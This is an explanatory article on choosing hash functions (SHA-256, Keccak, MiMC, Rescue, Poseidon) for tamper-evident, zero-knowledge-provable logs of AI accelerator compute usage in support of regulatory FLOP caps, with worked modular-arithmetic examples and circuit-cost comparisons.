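# Poseidon, Rescue, MiMC, SHA-256 and Keccak for hash-chained logs of AI chip usage

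## What a hash-chained usage log is and what its hash function must do

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's H100. A usage log is a list of records in which the chip reports how much work it has done. Each record holds counter values, a time or sequence number and the chip's identifier. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. If the function is secure, nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. The log is a hash chain if the chip hashes each new record together with the previous record's digest. Altering an old record then changes every digest that follows it, so the alteration can be detected.

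Almost any well-studied hash works for an ordinary log. The choice gets harder when the chip's owner wants to prove a fact about the records while keeping them secret. The proof then has to include the hash computation, and a function that runs fast on a processor can be slow to prove. Cryptographers have designed hashes such as MiMC, Rescue and Poseidon to make these proofs faster, but they are newer than SHA-256, so analysts have had less time to attack them.

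### Why a chip would log its own work

Regulators have begun to use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of its capabilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) has high-impact capabilities, and it puts extra duties on the developer. US Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until it was revoked in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed twenty hardware mechanisms and the policies that might use them, and found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them.

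A cloud company can sometimes check what its customers report, but a developer with its own data centre has no such intermediary. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how such a developer could cheat simply by declaring that 80% of its machines serve users and 20% train, while using the whole facility for one training run. Verification between states is harder because there may be no inspector whom all sides would allow inside. Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which put a small, auditable "guarantee processor" beside the accelerator, inside an enclosure that resists tampering or at least shows it. The processor monitors the work and issues signed statements about it.

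*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the simplest version compute accounting. Meters on the chip count its activity, and a protected module signs the readings with a private key that never leaves the device. Only the holder of the private key can compute this digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, so a regulator can tell that the readings came from that chip. O'Gara and colleagues want the meters to cover arithmetic operations, total instructions, use of the tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices), memory traffic and traffic leaving the chip.

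A log's designers must decide how much detail to keep. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might run ten kernels (small programs) a second and that each takes about a kilobyte to describe. That is 10 KB a second for one chip and a gigabyte a second for a workload on 100,000 chips. Counts take far less space. Their sketch of a FLOP log for a cluster gives each source of data one bit for its type, a 16-byte session identifier, 12 bytes for the count and, for data from outside the cluster, a 32-byte hash. A million sources then need about 30 MB. The log keeps sources separate to avoid counting work twice. If one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back, a single running tally could reach 5,000, though the two chips did only 3,000. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a similar idea,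 in which each intermediate result travels with a "receipt" for the computation that produced it. Neither design is a hash chain, but a chain's records could include these values.

A usage log with a provable total is suited to verifying a cap on training FLOP. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in a different check, that monitored chips only run permitted models and do no training at all. Lui considers a FLOP cap arguably harder to verify, but it would let some training continue.

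### What ships today and what is still a proposal

Some of the parts needed for such a log already exist. According to Ansari's account of a RAND report, the H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, data links and power. It also has keys fused into the silicon at manufacture, a boot process that accepts only signed firmware, and attestation, which is a signed report on the device's state. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, points to comparable mechanisms outside AI, such as the iPhone's block on unauthorised applications and Google's remote checks on the chips in its data centres.

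However, the existing counters are of little use against their owner because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, the user can control and reset them. Manufacturers added them for debugging and performance tuning. A usage log needs meters that the user cannot reset, and a counter that keeps its value when the power fails. Such a counter is awkward to build because flash memory is slow to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the value perhaps once an hour, with a capacitor that supplies enough energy for one last save if the power fails.

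Ansari classifies on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototypes. Ansari also repeats an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that wide deployment would take four more years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEG modules as still conceptual. Petrie and Aarne do mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures power draw. Interest has grown since then. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers in May to discuss evidence about AI systems, including zero-knowledge proofs. Still, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged on 1 December in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools were not ready to deploy.

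Hash-linked records of GPU behaviour already exist in software. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes an archive in which hashes link every benchmark figure to the observation and the check behind it, and a reader can audit the whole archive offline in a single pass. That helps readers check benchmarks, but a usage log has to work even when the person holding the archive wants to change it. The chip rather than its owner must therefore compute and sign the digests.

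### The chain and its signed head

Let h₀ be a public starting value and r₁, r₂, …, rₙ the usage records in order. For each new record the chip computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where H is the hash function. The latest digest, hₙ, is the chain head. The chip's root of trust, the small protected processor that holds its keys, signs the head together with the number of records n. The records themselves can sit on an ordinary disk in the owner's possession.

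Suppose a log has three records with counts of 40, 900 and 60, and its owner wants to change the 900 to 100. Changing r₂ changes h₂. Since h₃ is computed from h₂, it changes too and no longer matches the signed head. Deleting the second record makes the last digest H(h₁, r₃), which doesn't match the signed head either. Swapping the second and third records also produces a mismatch.

If a false log of n records leads to the same head as the true one, whoever made it has found a collision in H. Because the logs differ, comparing them step by step backward from the head must reach a step where the inputs to H differ. At the first such step, two different inputs have produced the same digest. A false log with more or fewer records does not match the signed n.

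*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) applies the same construction to a model that keeps changing after release, hashing the model's weights at each step together with the previous digest. It shows formally that a validator can certify the whole history by checking only the last digest. This covers only the history up to that digest, so an owner could still present last month's head, correctly signed, and leave out everything since. To prevent that, the verifier can send a fresh random number for the chip to sign along with the current head. The chip must also be unable to return to an earlier state, or an owner could cut the power before a save and start a second branch of the log from an old digest. This is one reason the counter has to survive power loss.

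A hash chain also cannot reveal a chip whose log the owner never shows. One answer, described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), is to tie each certificate to the GPU-hours spent producing it. If the verifier knows how many chips the owner has, and the owner claims that nearly all of them ran continuously, only the full set of certificates adds up to the right number of hours. Physical measurement is another check. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a sensor around a GPU's supply and fitted a model to the current drawn during permitted work. The resulting monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if an adversarial owner trains during the initial recording, the monitor can miss hidden training later without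 any sign of trouble.

### The claim to be proved

An owner could satisfy a regulator by handing over the records. But a detailed log shows when a company trained, for how long and on how many chips, and developers have commercial reasons to keep that private. What the owner wants to establish is narrower:

*These hidden records hash to this signed head, and their total is below T.*

The owner claims to know records r₁, …, rₙ such that hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ) at every step, the last digest equals the signed hₙ, and c₁ + … + cₙ < T, where cᵢ is the operation count in rᵢ and T is the agreed limit. The verifier knows h₀, hₙ, n and T. Because the head hₙ is public, the verifier can check the chip's signature on it outside the proof.

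A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that such a claim is true without revealing the hidden part. *SZKP* (2024), a paper on hardware for generating these proofs, describes the prover in standard terms as showing knowledge of a computation on a private witness and a public input. Here the witness is the list of records. The most widely used kind of proof, the zkSNARK, is a few hundred bytes long and is sent in one message. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), verification takes milliseconds to seconds, and the prover does nearly all the computation. It also stresses that the guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions, whereas trusted hardware requires trust in a chip vendor.

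For a usage log, that advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the verifier still has to trust the meter and the signing key, both of which the vendor made. The guarantee processor could instead add up the counts itself and sign "below T", which would take much less computation. Petrie and Aarne have this kind of automatic check in mind, and liken it to a zero-knowledge proof backed by hardware. The cryptographic proof is worth the extra computation when a question comes up after the chip has written its log, when one claim has to cover thousands of chips, or when the parties cannot agree on whose code should read the records. It also takes far less computation than proving the training run, because it repeats only some hashes and additions. Ansari cites Yonadav Shavit, who proposed an early scheme for monitoring training and judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at the scale of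 a training run.

### Why bit operations cost so much

Most proof systems do their arithmetic in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). The simplest kind is a prime field, the integers modulo a prime p. With p = 7, 5 + 4 = 2 and 5 × 4 = 6, because each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 7. In practice p is much larger, from about 31 bits to more than 250.

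The prover has to express the claim as equations in the field, called constraints. The number of constraints roughly indicates how much computation the prover must do. In one common form, each constraint allows a single multiplication and any number of additions. To show that y = x³, the prover supplies an intermediate value t and satisfies two constraints, t = x · x and y = t · x.

Now consider XOR, the operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. A processor XORs two 32-bit words in one instruction. In a large prime field a word is just a number, and no short formula in field arithmetic gives the XOR of two such numbers. The prover has to split each word into bits. Every bit b needs a constraint such as b · (b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy; that makes 64 constraints for the two words. The XOR of bits a and b is a + b − 2ab, which adds one multiplication for each of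 the 32 positions. The total is 96 constraints, before the equations that tie the bits back to the words, for something a processor does in one step. A designer can reuse bits already split, so the average is lower, but SHA-256 and Keccak consist largely of operations like this. (In a binary field, where addition is XOR, the operation costs no multiplication at all, and some newer proof systems exploit that.)

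The comparison with T also needs bits because "less than" has no meaning for remainders. Modulo 7, for example, 6 and −1 are the same number. But the prover makes that comparison only once for the whole log, while the hash runs at least once for every record, so hashing accounts for most of the proof's computation.

### Which forgery each property blocks

The log should be designed to resist attack by the chip's owner, who chooses the workloads, stores the records, controls the power supply and has a data centre full of fast processors to search for a forgery. The hash can help only if the owner cannot extract the signing key, reset the meters or alter the circuit that writes the log. An owner who can do any of these can get false records signed. O'Gara and colleagues list the meters and the secure enclaves among the likely targets.

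A hash function should have three security properties. The last column gives the work a brute-force attack would need against an ideal hash with a 256-bit digest.

| Property | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker must find | Hash computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | A digest | Any input that produces it | About 2²⁵⁶ |
| Second-preimage resistance | An input and its digest | A different input with that digest | About 2²⁵⁶ |
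| Collision resistance | Nothing | Any two inputs with the same digest | About 2¹²⁸ |

Preimage resistance stops someone who has a signed head and no records from inventing a harmless log to fit it. An owner would be in that position if the chip kept its records sealed and released only the head. Preimage resistance also helps keep records secret, but a verifier who sees two successive digests can still guess the record between them and test each guess. If the count is uncertain by 40 bits and the rest of the record is predictable, a machine that computes ten billion hashes a second can test every possibility in under two minutes. No hash function prevents this, so the chip has to put a random value, unknown to the verifier, into every record.

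In the usual case, the owner has records that the chip wrote and wants to replace one with a record showing a smaller count. The true record and its digest are fixed, so the owner needs a second preimage, which must also be a valid record with the right chip identifier and sequence number. A long log makes the search slightly easier if a forged stretch may rejoin the true chain anywhere. With 2³⁰ records, about a billion, the work drops from 2²⁵⁶ to about 2²²⁶, which is still infeasible. If the proof also checks that the sequence numbers are consecutive, the forged stretch can rejoin at only one place.

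Collisions matter if the owner can steer what the chip writes. An owner who can predict the previous digest and everything the chip will add to the next record can search in advance for two valid records with the same digest, one with a high count and one with a low count. The owner then runs a workload that makes the chip write the first, and later uses the second as the witness. Hitting an exact count and timestamp is difficult, but a similar attack succeeded in 2008 against the older hash function MD5. Researchers predicted the serial number and second of issue of a certificate from a commercial certificate authority, which let them obtain one that collided with a certificate they had forged.

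Fields the owner can influence make this attack easier. A record whose only variable part is a 96-bit count allows about 2¹⁹¹ pairs, each with a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of colliding, so there is probably no collision among the possible versions of a single record. Petrie and Aarne's FLOP log makes a collision more likely to exist because it includes a 32-byte hash of outside data, which the owner can vary at will by changing a byte of the data. The random value that protects secrecy also defends against this attack if the owner cannot learn it until the chip has hashed the record. Any search then has to start afterwards, so the owner needs a second preimage. A cautious designer would still require collision resistance, since this defence depends on a random number generator inside a chip that the attacker owns.

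The digest must also be long enough to resist collisions. Halving it from 256 to 128 bits would save space and some proving work, but a brute-force search could then find a collision in about 2⁶⁴ steps. Ten thousand accelerators, each computing ten billion hashes a second, would finish that search in a little over two days, compared with around 10¹⁷ years for a 256-bit digest.

These figures assume that no attack on the chosen hash function is faster than brute force, and the candidates differ mainly on this point.

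### The five hash functions

SHA-256, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2002, builds a 256-bit digest from bit operations and 32-bit additions. Keccak won NIST's public competition for a new hash in 2012 and became the basis of the SHA-3 standard in 2015. It applies bit operations to a state of 1,600 bits. MiMC (2016) works in a finite field, where it repeatedly adds a constant and raises the result to a small power, usually three. Rescue (2019) alternates a small power with its inverse, a root that is slow to compute but quick to check. Poseidon, also from 2019, uses small powers too, but in most rounds it applies them to only one element of its state, which saves work.

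Hardware proposals that name a hash function have so far tended to choose one of the two older ones, SHA-256 or Keccak. Petrie and Aarne's sample code for approving firmware updates uses SHA-256, and *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* suggests SHA-3, the standardized version of Keccak, with a 256-bit digest. In both designs an ordinary processor recomputes the hash, so the amount of computation the hash would need inside a proof is not an issue.

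## How SHA-256, Keccak, MiMC, Rescue and Poseidon compute a digest

All five functions keep a block of data, called the state, and repeatedly apply a short sequence of operations to it, called a round. Part of the round has to be nonlinear, because an attacker can undo any number of linear steps by solving linear equations. Another part mixes the state, so that a change in one part of it spreads to the rest. Most rounds also add a different public constant, so that no two rounds are alike. SHA-256 and Keccak get their nonlinearity from logic gates and carries, while MiMC, Rescue and Poseidon get it by raising elements of a finite field to powers.

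### SHA-256 and its feed-forward

NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* defines SHA-256 on 32-bit words. The chip first pads the message with a 1 bit, some zeros and the message's length as a 64-bit number, to bring the total to a multiple of 512 bits. It then processes the message one 512-bit block at a time, carrying eight words (256 bits) from each block to the next. The eight starting words come from the square roots of the first eight primes, which leaves little room to hide a weakness in them.

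The block's sixteen words grow into a schedule of 64. The first sixteen entries are the block itself, and every later one is

Wₜ = σ₁(Wₜ₋₂) + Wₜ₋₇ + σ₀(Wₜ₋₁₅) + Wₜ₋₁₆

where addition wraps around at 2³². The function σ₀ XORs together three copies of a word, two rotated right by 7 and 18 places and one shifted right by 3. σ₁ does the same with 17, 19 and 10.

Then come 64 steps, each of which uses one schedule word Wₜ and one constant Kₜ. With the eight carried words named a to h, a step computes

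T₁ = h + Σ₁(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + Kₜ + Wₜ

T₂ = Σ₀(a) + Maj(a, b, c)

Σ₀ and Σ₁ again XOR three rotated copies of a word. Ch, for "choose", takes a bit from f wherever e has a 1 and from g wherever e has a 0. Maj takes the majority bit at each position of its three input words. Every word then moves one place along and h drops out. The new a is T₁ + T₂, and the new e is the old d plus T₁. Each step computes new values for only two words, which is why SHA-256 needs so many steps.

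After the last step, the chip adds the eight words it started the block with to the eight it ended with. The hash's security depends on this addition, called a feed-forward. Anyone who knows the block can reverse the 64 steps, because each step keeps six of the old words and the other two can be recovered by subtraction. Without the feed-forward, an attacker could compute forward from the starting value with 2¹²⁸ first blocks and backward from a target digest with 2¹²⁸ second blocks, and expect to find a match. This would reduce the work of finding a preimage from about 2²⁵⁶ to about 2¹²⁸ hash computations.

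The block size determines how large a usage record can be before it needs a second block. Padding takes up at least 65 bits, so a single block holds 55 whole bytes of message. The previous digest uses 32 of them and leaves 23 for the record, enough for a 12-byte count and an 8-byte sequence number but not for a chip identifier and a random value as well. A second block raises the limit for the record to 87 bytes.

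### Keccak and the sponge

Keccak's permutation works on 1,600 bits, arranged as a 5-by-5 array of 64-bit words called lanes. In its SHA-3 standard, NIST specifies 24 rounds of five steps:

- θ XORs each bit with the parities of two neighbouring columns of five bits.
- ρ rotates each lane by a fixed distance of its own.
- π moves the lanes to new positions.
- χ replaces each bit a with a ⊕ (¬b ∧ c), where b and c are the next two bits in its row.
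- ι XORs a round constant into one lane.

The AND in χ is the only nonlinear operation, and it occurs 1,600 times in a round and 38,400 times in the whole permutation. Everything else is XOR or a reordering of bits, so Keccak suits a binary field. The Keccak Team's *Keccak specifications summary* gives the function in pseudo-code.

All five steps are invertible, so anyone can run the permutation backward. The one-way behaviour comes from the sponge construction, which divides the state into the rate and the capacity. The chip starts with a state of zeros, XORs the first block of the message into the rate, applies the permutation, XORs in the next block, and so on. When the message runs out, it reads the digest from the rate. The chip never XORs message bits into the capacity or outputs capacity bits. To run the sponge backward, an attacker has to guess the final capacity and arrive at an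 initial capacity of all zeros. If the permutation has no exploitable structure, attacks on the construction take about 2^(c/2) calls to the permutation, where c is the capacity in bits.

SHA3-256 has a rate of 1,088 bits and a capacity of 512 bits. One call to the permutation absorbs 135 bytes of message. The previous digest takes up 32 of those bytes and leaves 103 for the record, so one call per record should be enough.

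In a specification, "Keccak" alone could mean either NIST's SHA3-256 or the original Keccak, which give different digests for the same record. NIST's version appends the bits 01 to every message before padding it, and the original does not. Ethereum's built-in hash follows the original.

### MiMC: add, cube, repeat

Albrecht, Grassi and colleagues (2016), in *MiMC*, cut a round down to

x → (x + k + cᵢ)³

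where x is a single field element, k a key and cᵢ the round constant. After the last round the function adds k once more. In this form MiMC is a block cipher, an invertible function that a key selects from a large family. Setting k to zero turns it into a fixed permutation, which can go into a sponge.

The original description of MiMC uses a binary field with 2ⁿ elements, where n is odd. A field with a prime number p of elements also works if 3 does not divide p − 1. Otherwise, different inputs can have the same cube, so the round is not invertible.

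The constants and the key make the output a polynomial with many terms. Without them, r rounds of cubing would produce only the single power x^(3^r). In small experiments, Albrecht and colleagues found about 73% of the possible terms after six rounds and, in a 17-bit field, nearly all of them after ten.

The number of rounds follows from the polynomial's degree, which triples every round and reaches 3^r after r of them. Two points determine a line, and in the same way d + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree d. An attacker who has collected 3^r + 1 inputs and outputs of the cipher can therefore reconstruct the whole function without learning the key. The designers choose r so that 3^r is at least the size of the field, at which point the attacker would need a table of every input:

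r = ⌈log₂ p / log₂ 3⌉

For a 129-bit field this is 129 / 1.585 = 81.4, rounded up to 82. Further rounds would not raise the degree, because xᵖ = x for every x in the field. The plain MiMC cipher uses exactly this number of rounds, while Poseidon's designers do a similar calculation and then add some rounds for safety.

MiMC would need 161 rounds of cubing in a 255-bit field. However, many zkSNARKs use the elliptic curve BLS12-381 or BN254, whose fields have 255 and 254 bits, and cubing is not invertible in either field. The next candidate is x⁵, which needs 110 rounds. Albrecht and colleagues looked at higher exponents of the form 2ᵗ − 1 and found no gain in prime fields, because each round then takes more multiplications and the total hardly changes.

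Another way round the problem is the Feistel variant, which keeps two elements and updates them as

(x_L, x_R) → (x_R + (x_L + k + cᵢ)³, x_L)

To undo a round, one recomputes the cube from x_L, which the round preserves, and subtracts it. The cube never has to be inverted, so the exponent 3 works in any field. This version needs twice as many rounds as the plain one, 164 for a pair of 129-bit elements, because an attacker can describe the state halfway through by working forward from the input and backward from the output, and each description has degree only about 3^(r/2). The plain version resists this attack because running it backward means taking cube roots, which have very high degree as polynomials.

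Albrecht and colleagues proposed MiMCHash-256 for hashing. It is a sponge whose state is a single element of a 1,025-bit field, with 512 bits of rate and 513 of capacity, and it takes 647 rounds by the same formula. Few proof systems use a field that large. In a 255-bit field, one option is to use the Feistel variant in a sponge, with one element for the rate and one for the capacity. Another is to use the keyed cipher with a feed-forward.

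### Three rounds by hand, modulo 101

The integers modulo 101 make a workable toy, because 3 and 100 have no common factor. The formula asks for five rounds here (log₂ 101 / log₂ 3 = 4.2), so three rounds are too few even by the toy's own standard: the degree only reaches 27. Let the constants be 0, 5 and 12. With the key at zero, an input of 10 gives

10³ = 1000 = 91

(91 + 5)³ = 96³ = 77

(77 + 12)³ = 89³ = 90

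The output is 90. Anyone can take the cube root of 90 to get 89, subtract 12 and work back to 10, so it is not yet a hash.

A link of the chain also has two inputs, the previous digest h and the record r. A sponge is no use with a single element, since there would be nothing left over for the capacity. The remedy is the Davies–Meyer construction, which Trevisani (2025), in *Flexible Modes for Arithmetization-Oriented Compression Functions*, sets beside the sponge. The record serves as the key, the previous digest is the input, and a feed-forward adds the previous digest to the result:

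H(h, r) = E_r(h) + h

where E_r is the cipher with key r. SHA-256 has the same shape, with the message block in place of the key. Suppose the public starting value is h₀ = 10 and the first record is a count of 40.

| Round | Add the record and the constant | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 40 + 0 = 50 | 63 |
| 2 | 63 + 40 + 5 = 7 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 + 40 + 12 = 92 | 79 |

Adding the key once more gives 79 + 40 = 18, and the feed-forward gives h₁ = 18 + 10 = 28. If the second record is 90, the same procedure starting from 28 gives h₂ = 12, which the chip signs.

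Suppose the owner rewrites the first record as 4. The three cubes become 17, 2 and 75, and h₁ becomes 89. The unchanged second record then leads to 70, so the signature on 12 no longer matches. But with 101 possible digests, the owner would need only a dozen or so tries to find two records with the same digest.

### Rescue: a slow root and a quick check

Rescue's state holds several field elements. Bouvier (2025), in *A Guided Tour through the Jungle of Arithmetization-Oriented Primitives*, draws a round as two steps. The first raises every element to a small power, such as x³ or x⁵, multiplies the state by a mixing matrix and adds constants. The second does the same, but takes the corresponding root instead of the power.

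In a finite field, taking a root means raising to a power, usually one with a huge exponent. Modulo 101, the cube root of x is x⁶⁷, because 3 × 67 = 201 and x¹⁰⁰ = 1 for every x except zero, so (x³)⁶⁷ = x²⁰¹ = x. Computing 40⁶⁷ by repeated squaring takes eight multiplications and gives 7. Checking that answer takes two, since 7³ = 343 ≡ 40 (mod 101). The difference grows with the size of the field. For the 255-bit field of BLS12-381, Bouvier gives the exponent for the fifth root, which has 64 hexadecimal digits. Raising a number to that exponent by repeated squaring takes 253 squarings and about 130 other multiplications, while computing x⁵ takes three multiplications.

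The prover computes y, the fifth root of x, outside the proof, supplies it as part of the witness, and proves only that y⁵ = x.

Rescue's designers accept the slow root step because it has a high degree. MiMC needs many rounds because cubing raises the degree slowly, while a single root brings it close to the size of the field. The same holds when Rescue is run backward, because its powers become roots. Rescue therefore needs few rounds, from 8 to 26 depending on the parameters, according to Bouvier.

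Rescue is much slower than Poseidon when a processor computes the hash without proving anything. In *Poseidon*, Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues (2021) list timings from a third party's implementation on a laptop processor. One Rescue permutation on three 255-bit elements took 0.525 milliseconds, about 16 times as long as Poseidon's 0.033. A chip that keeps a usage log has to compute the hash for every record it writes, even if nobody asks for a proof.

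### Poseidon: full rounds outside, partial rounds inside

Each round of Poseidon adds a constant to each of the t elements in the state, applies the S-box, and multiplies the state by a t × t matrix. The S-box is the smallest power that is invertible in the field, which is x³ where that works and x⁵ for BLS12-381 and BN254. Unlike Rescue, Poseidon does not compute roots. A full round applies the S-box to all t elements, and a partial round applies it to only one. Half of the full rounds come at the beginning and half at the end, with the partial rounds between them.

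Poseidon mixes full and partial rounds to resist two families of attack. Statistical attacks track the difference between two inputs as it spreads through the state, and the best defence is to make that difference pass through many S-boxes, which full rounds do. Algebraic attacks write the function as polynomials and try to solve them. A higher degree makes this harder, and one S-box in a round raises the degree as fast as three. At width 3, three partial rounds use as many S-boxes as one full round, but they can multiply the degree by 5³ = 125, while the full round multiplies it by 5.

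The interpolation argument from MiMC also applies to Poseidon, but with a lower target. Grassi and colleagues aim for 128 bits of security, so the attack only has to take 2¹²⁸ steps, even though the field has about 2²⁵⁵ elements. The first power of 5 above 2¹²⁸ is 5⁵⁶, so this requires 56 rounds, plus one more to allow for a width of 3. Resisting the statistical attacks requires at least six full rounds. The designers then added two full rounds and 7.5% more partial rounds to the minimum implied by all the known attacks, a margin they call arbitrary. For a 255-bit field and width 3, this gives 8 full and 57 partial rounds, with 81 S-boxes in total, compared with 195 if all 65 rounds were full.

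The matrix is maximum distance separable (MDS). If k of the t inputs change, at least t + 1 − k of the outputs change, which is the most that any matrix can guarantee. Rescue also uses an MDS matrix. Poseidon's is a Cauchy matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is 1/(xᵢ + yⱼ) and the xᵢ and yⱼ are all distinct. For example, modulo 101, x = (0, 1) and y = (2, 3) give the rows (51, 34) and (34, 76), because 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 equal 51, 34 and 76. Adding 1 to the first input then changes the outputs by 51 and 34.

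Some MDS matrices still let a difference avoid the single S-box for many partial rounds, so the designers test each candidate and discard any that do. They also draw the constants and matrices from a fixed pseudo-random generator, since someone free to pick them could plant a weakness.

### What Poseidon2 changed

Poseidon multiplies its state by a t × t matrix in every round, which for a general matrix takes t² multiplications by constants. That is 9 at width 3 and 576 at width 24, and narrow fields need wide states. These multiplications add little to many kinds of proof, but a processor or chip still has to carry them out. Grassi and colleagues had already rewritten the partial rounds with about 2t such multiplications. Grassi, Khovratovich and Schofnegger (2023) went further in Poseidon2 and replaced the matrices.

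In a partial round each element now becomes

yᵢ = (Dᵢ − 1) · xᵢ + (x₁ + … + xₜ)

where the Dᵢ are constants. Aztec, whose Barretenberg library generates zero-knowledge proofs, stores Dᵢ − 1 directly for this purpose. The sum is the same for every element, so a state of 24 elements takes 24 multiplications and some additions. For full rounds at widths 2 and 3, code from Espresso Systems simply adds the sum of the state to each element, with no general multiplication at all. Wider states use a matrix assembled from 4 × 4 blocks. Poseidon2 also applies the full-round matrix once before the first round, so that the inputs mix before they meet an S-box. The S-boxes and the order of the rounds stay as they were.

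The saving comes with weaker security, because the new matrices are not MDS at larger widths. Khovratovich (2026) writes in *Poseidon Initiative 2026* that the Poseidon Initiative, a research and bounty programme for the hash, moved away from Poseidon2 because of an attack that exploits this.

Two implementations of Poseidon2 can compute different functions. According to a comment in Espresso Systems' code, its width 4 version follows Plonky3, another proof library, which differs from both the Poseidon2 paper and the reference implementation. At that width, a chip built from the paper and a prover built on Plonky3 would compute different digests from the same input. The specification of a log should therefore include test vectors, which are sample inputs with their correct digests.

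### Field size, width and mode

A digest needs about 256 bits for 128-bit collision resistance, so the number of field elements in it depends on the size of the field. One element is enough in a 255-bit field. Digests over a 31-bit field usually have eight elements, or 248 bits, so finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁴ hash computations, slightly short of the 2¹²⁸ target. The capacity of a sponge is sized the same way, with one element in the larger field and eight in the smaller one.

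For example, a record with a 96-bit count, a 64-bit sequence number, a 64-bit chip identifier and a 128-bit random value is 352 bits long and needs two elements of a 255-bit field. Adding the previous digest gives each link three inputs. Poseidon at width 3 has a rate of two, so it needs two calls to the permutation. Aztec runs Poseidon2 at width 4 with a rate of three, which takes all three inputs in one call. Width 5 has room for a fourth input, and Grassi and colleagues recommend it for objects whose individual fields will later be used in a proof, as the counts in a usage log would be. A designer could then give the count its own element, so the prover could add up the counts without first splitting an element into its parts.

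The capacity can start at a nonzero value, which Grassi and colleagues use to record what the hash is for, a precaution known as domain separation. For inputs of fixed length, the starting value is the length times 2⁶⁴, plus the number of output elements minus one, so a link with three inputs and one output would start from 3 · 2⁶⁴. Hashing the same three values for another purpose, with another starting value, would give an unrelated digest.

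KoalaBear is the field of integers modulo the prime p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1. Since p − 1 = 127 × 2²⁴ is not divisible by 3, the S-box can be x³. An element can hold any 30-bit string but not every 31-bit one, so the 352-bit record takes twelve elements. The previous digest takes eight more, giving the link twenty inputs.

The twenty inputs need two calls in a sponge of width 24, which reserves eight elements for the capacity and takes sixteen inputs per call. They fit into one call in compression mode, where the input can fill all 24 elements. The chip applies the permutation, adds the original input to the output as a feed-forward, and keeps eight elements as the digest. In the same mode, a permutation of width 16 can compress two eight-element digests into one, as hash trees require, or a previous digest and a record of up to 240 bits.

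According to Trevisani, a sponge accepts inputs of flexible length, while a compression function takes more input per call. Usage records can all have the same length, so a log loses little by using a compression function. However, the compression function must keep its feed-forward. If the chip only truncated the permutation's output to eight elements, anyone could fill the other sixteen with any values, run the permutation backward, and produce unlimited colliding inputs. Each input would contain an arbitrary previous digest, so this would not immediately break the chain, but the designer could no longer argue that falsifying a log requires a collision that is hard to find.

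The table gives the usual parameters for 128-bit security. The MiMC rows come from applying the designers' formula to x⁵, and the KoalaBear rows are Plonky3's settings for Poseidon2.

| Function | Field | Width in elements | Nonlinear step | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | Bits | 256-bit value, 512-bit block | Ch, Maj, carries | 64 steps |
| SHA3-256 | Bits | 1,600-bit state | AND | 24 |
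| MiMC | 255-bit prime | 1 | x⁵ | 110 |
| MiMC, Feistel | 255-bit prime | 2 | x⁵ | 220 |
| Rescue | 255-bit prime | 3 | x⁵ and its root | 16 |
| Rescue | 255-bit prime | 5 | x⁵ and its root | 10 |
| Poseidon | 255-bit prime | 3 | x⁵ | 8 full, 57 partial |
| Poseidon | 255-bit prime | 5 | x⁵ | 8 full, 60 partial |
| Poseidon2 | 254-bit prime | 4 | x⁵ | 8 full, 56 partial |
| Poseidon2 | KoalaBear, 31-bit | 16 | x³ | 8 full, 20 partial |
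| Poseidon2 | KoalaBear, 31-bit | 24 | x³ | 8 full, 23 partial |

KoalaBear needs far fewer partial rounds than the large fields, even though x³ raises the degree more slowly than x⁵, because the degree in any one element cannot usefully exceed p. Twenty rounds of x³ can raise the degree to 3²⁰, which is already larger than a 31-bit prime.

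## Counting the size of each hash as a circuit over a prime field

The full list of equations for a computation is its circuit. A hash's circuit size depends on the operations in each round and on the form of equation the proof system uses, so a hash with fewer rounds can still take more work to prove. Keccak has 24 rounds and MiMC has at least 91, but one Keccak permutation takes about 400 times as many equations as one call to MiMC.

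### R1CS and AIR

In a rank-1 constraint system (R1CS), the format of the earlier examples, every constraint has the form

(sum) · (sum) = (sum)

where each sum can include any of the prover's values, multiplied by constants. Adding a round constant or multiplying the state by a fixed matrix therefore costs nothing, because the result fits inside the brackets of the next constraint. Groth16, a zkSNARK whose proofs take up less than 200 bytes, uses this form, and Grassi and colleagues treat its prover's work as proportional to the number of constraints.

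An algebraic intermediate representation (AIR) is a table with one row for each step of the computation. A few polynomial rules connect each row to the next, and the prover shows that they hold all the way down. The three-round MiMC example modulo 101 fits into one column, with the entries 10, 91, 77 and 90 and the rule

next = (current + c)³

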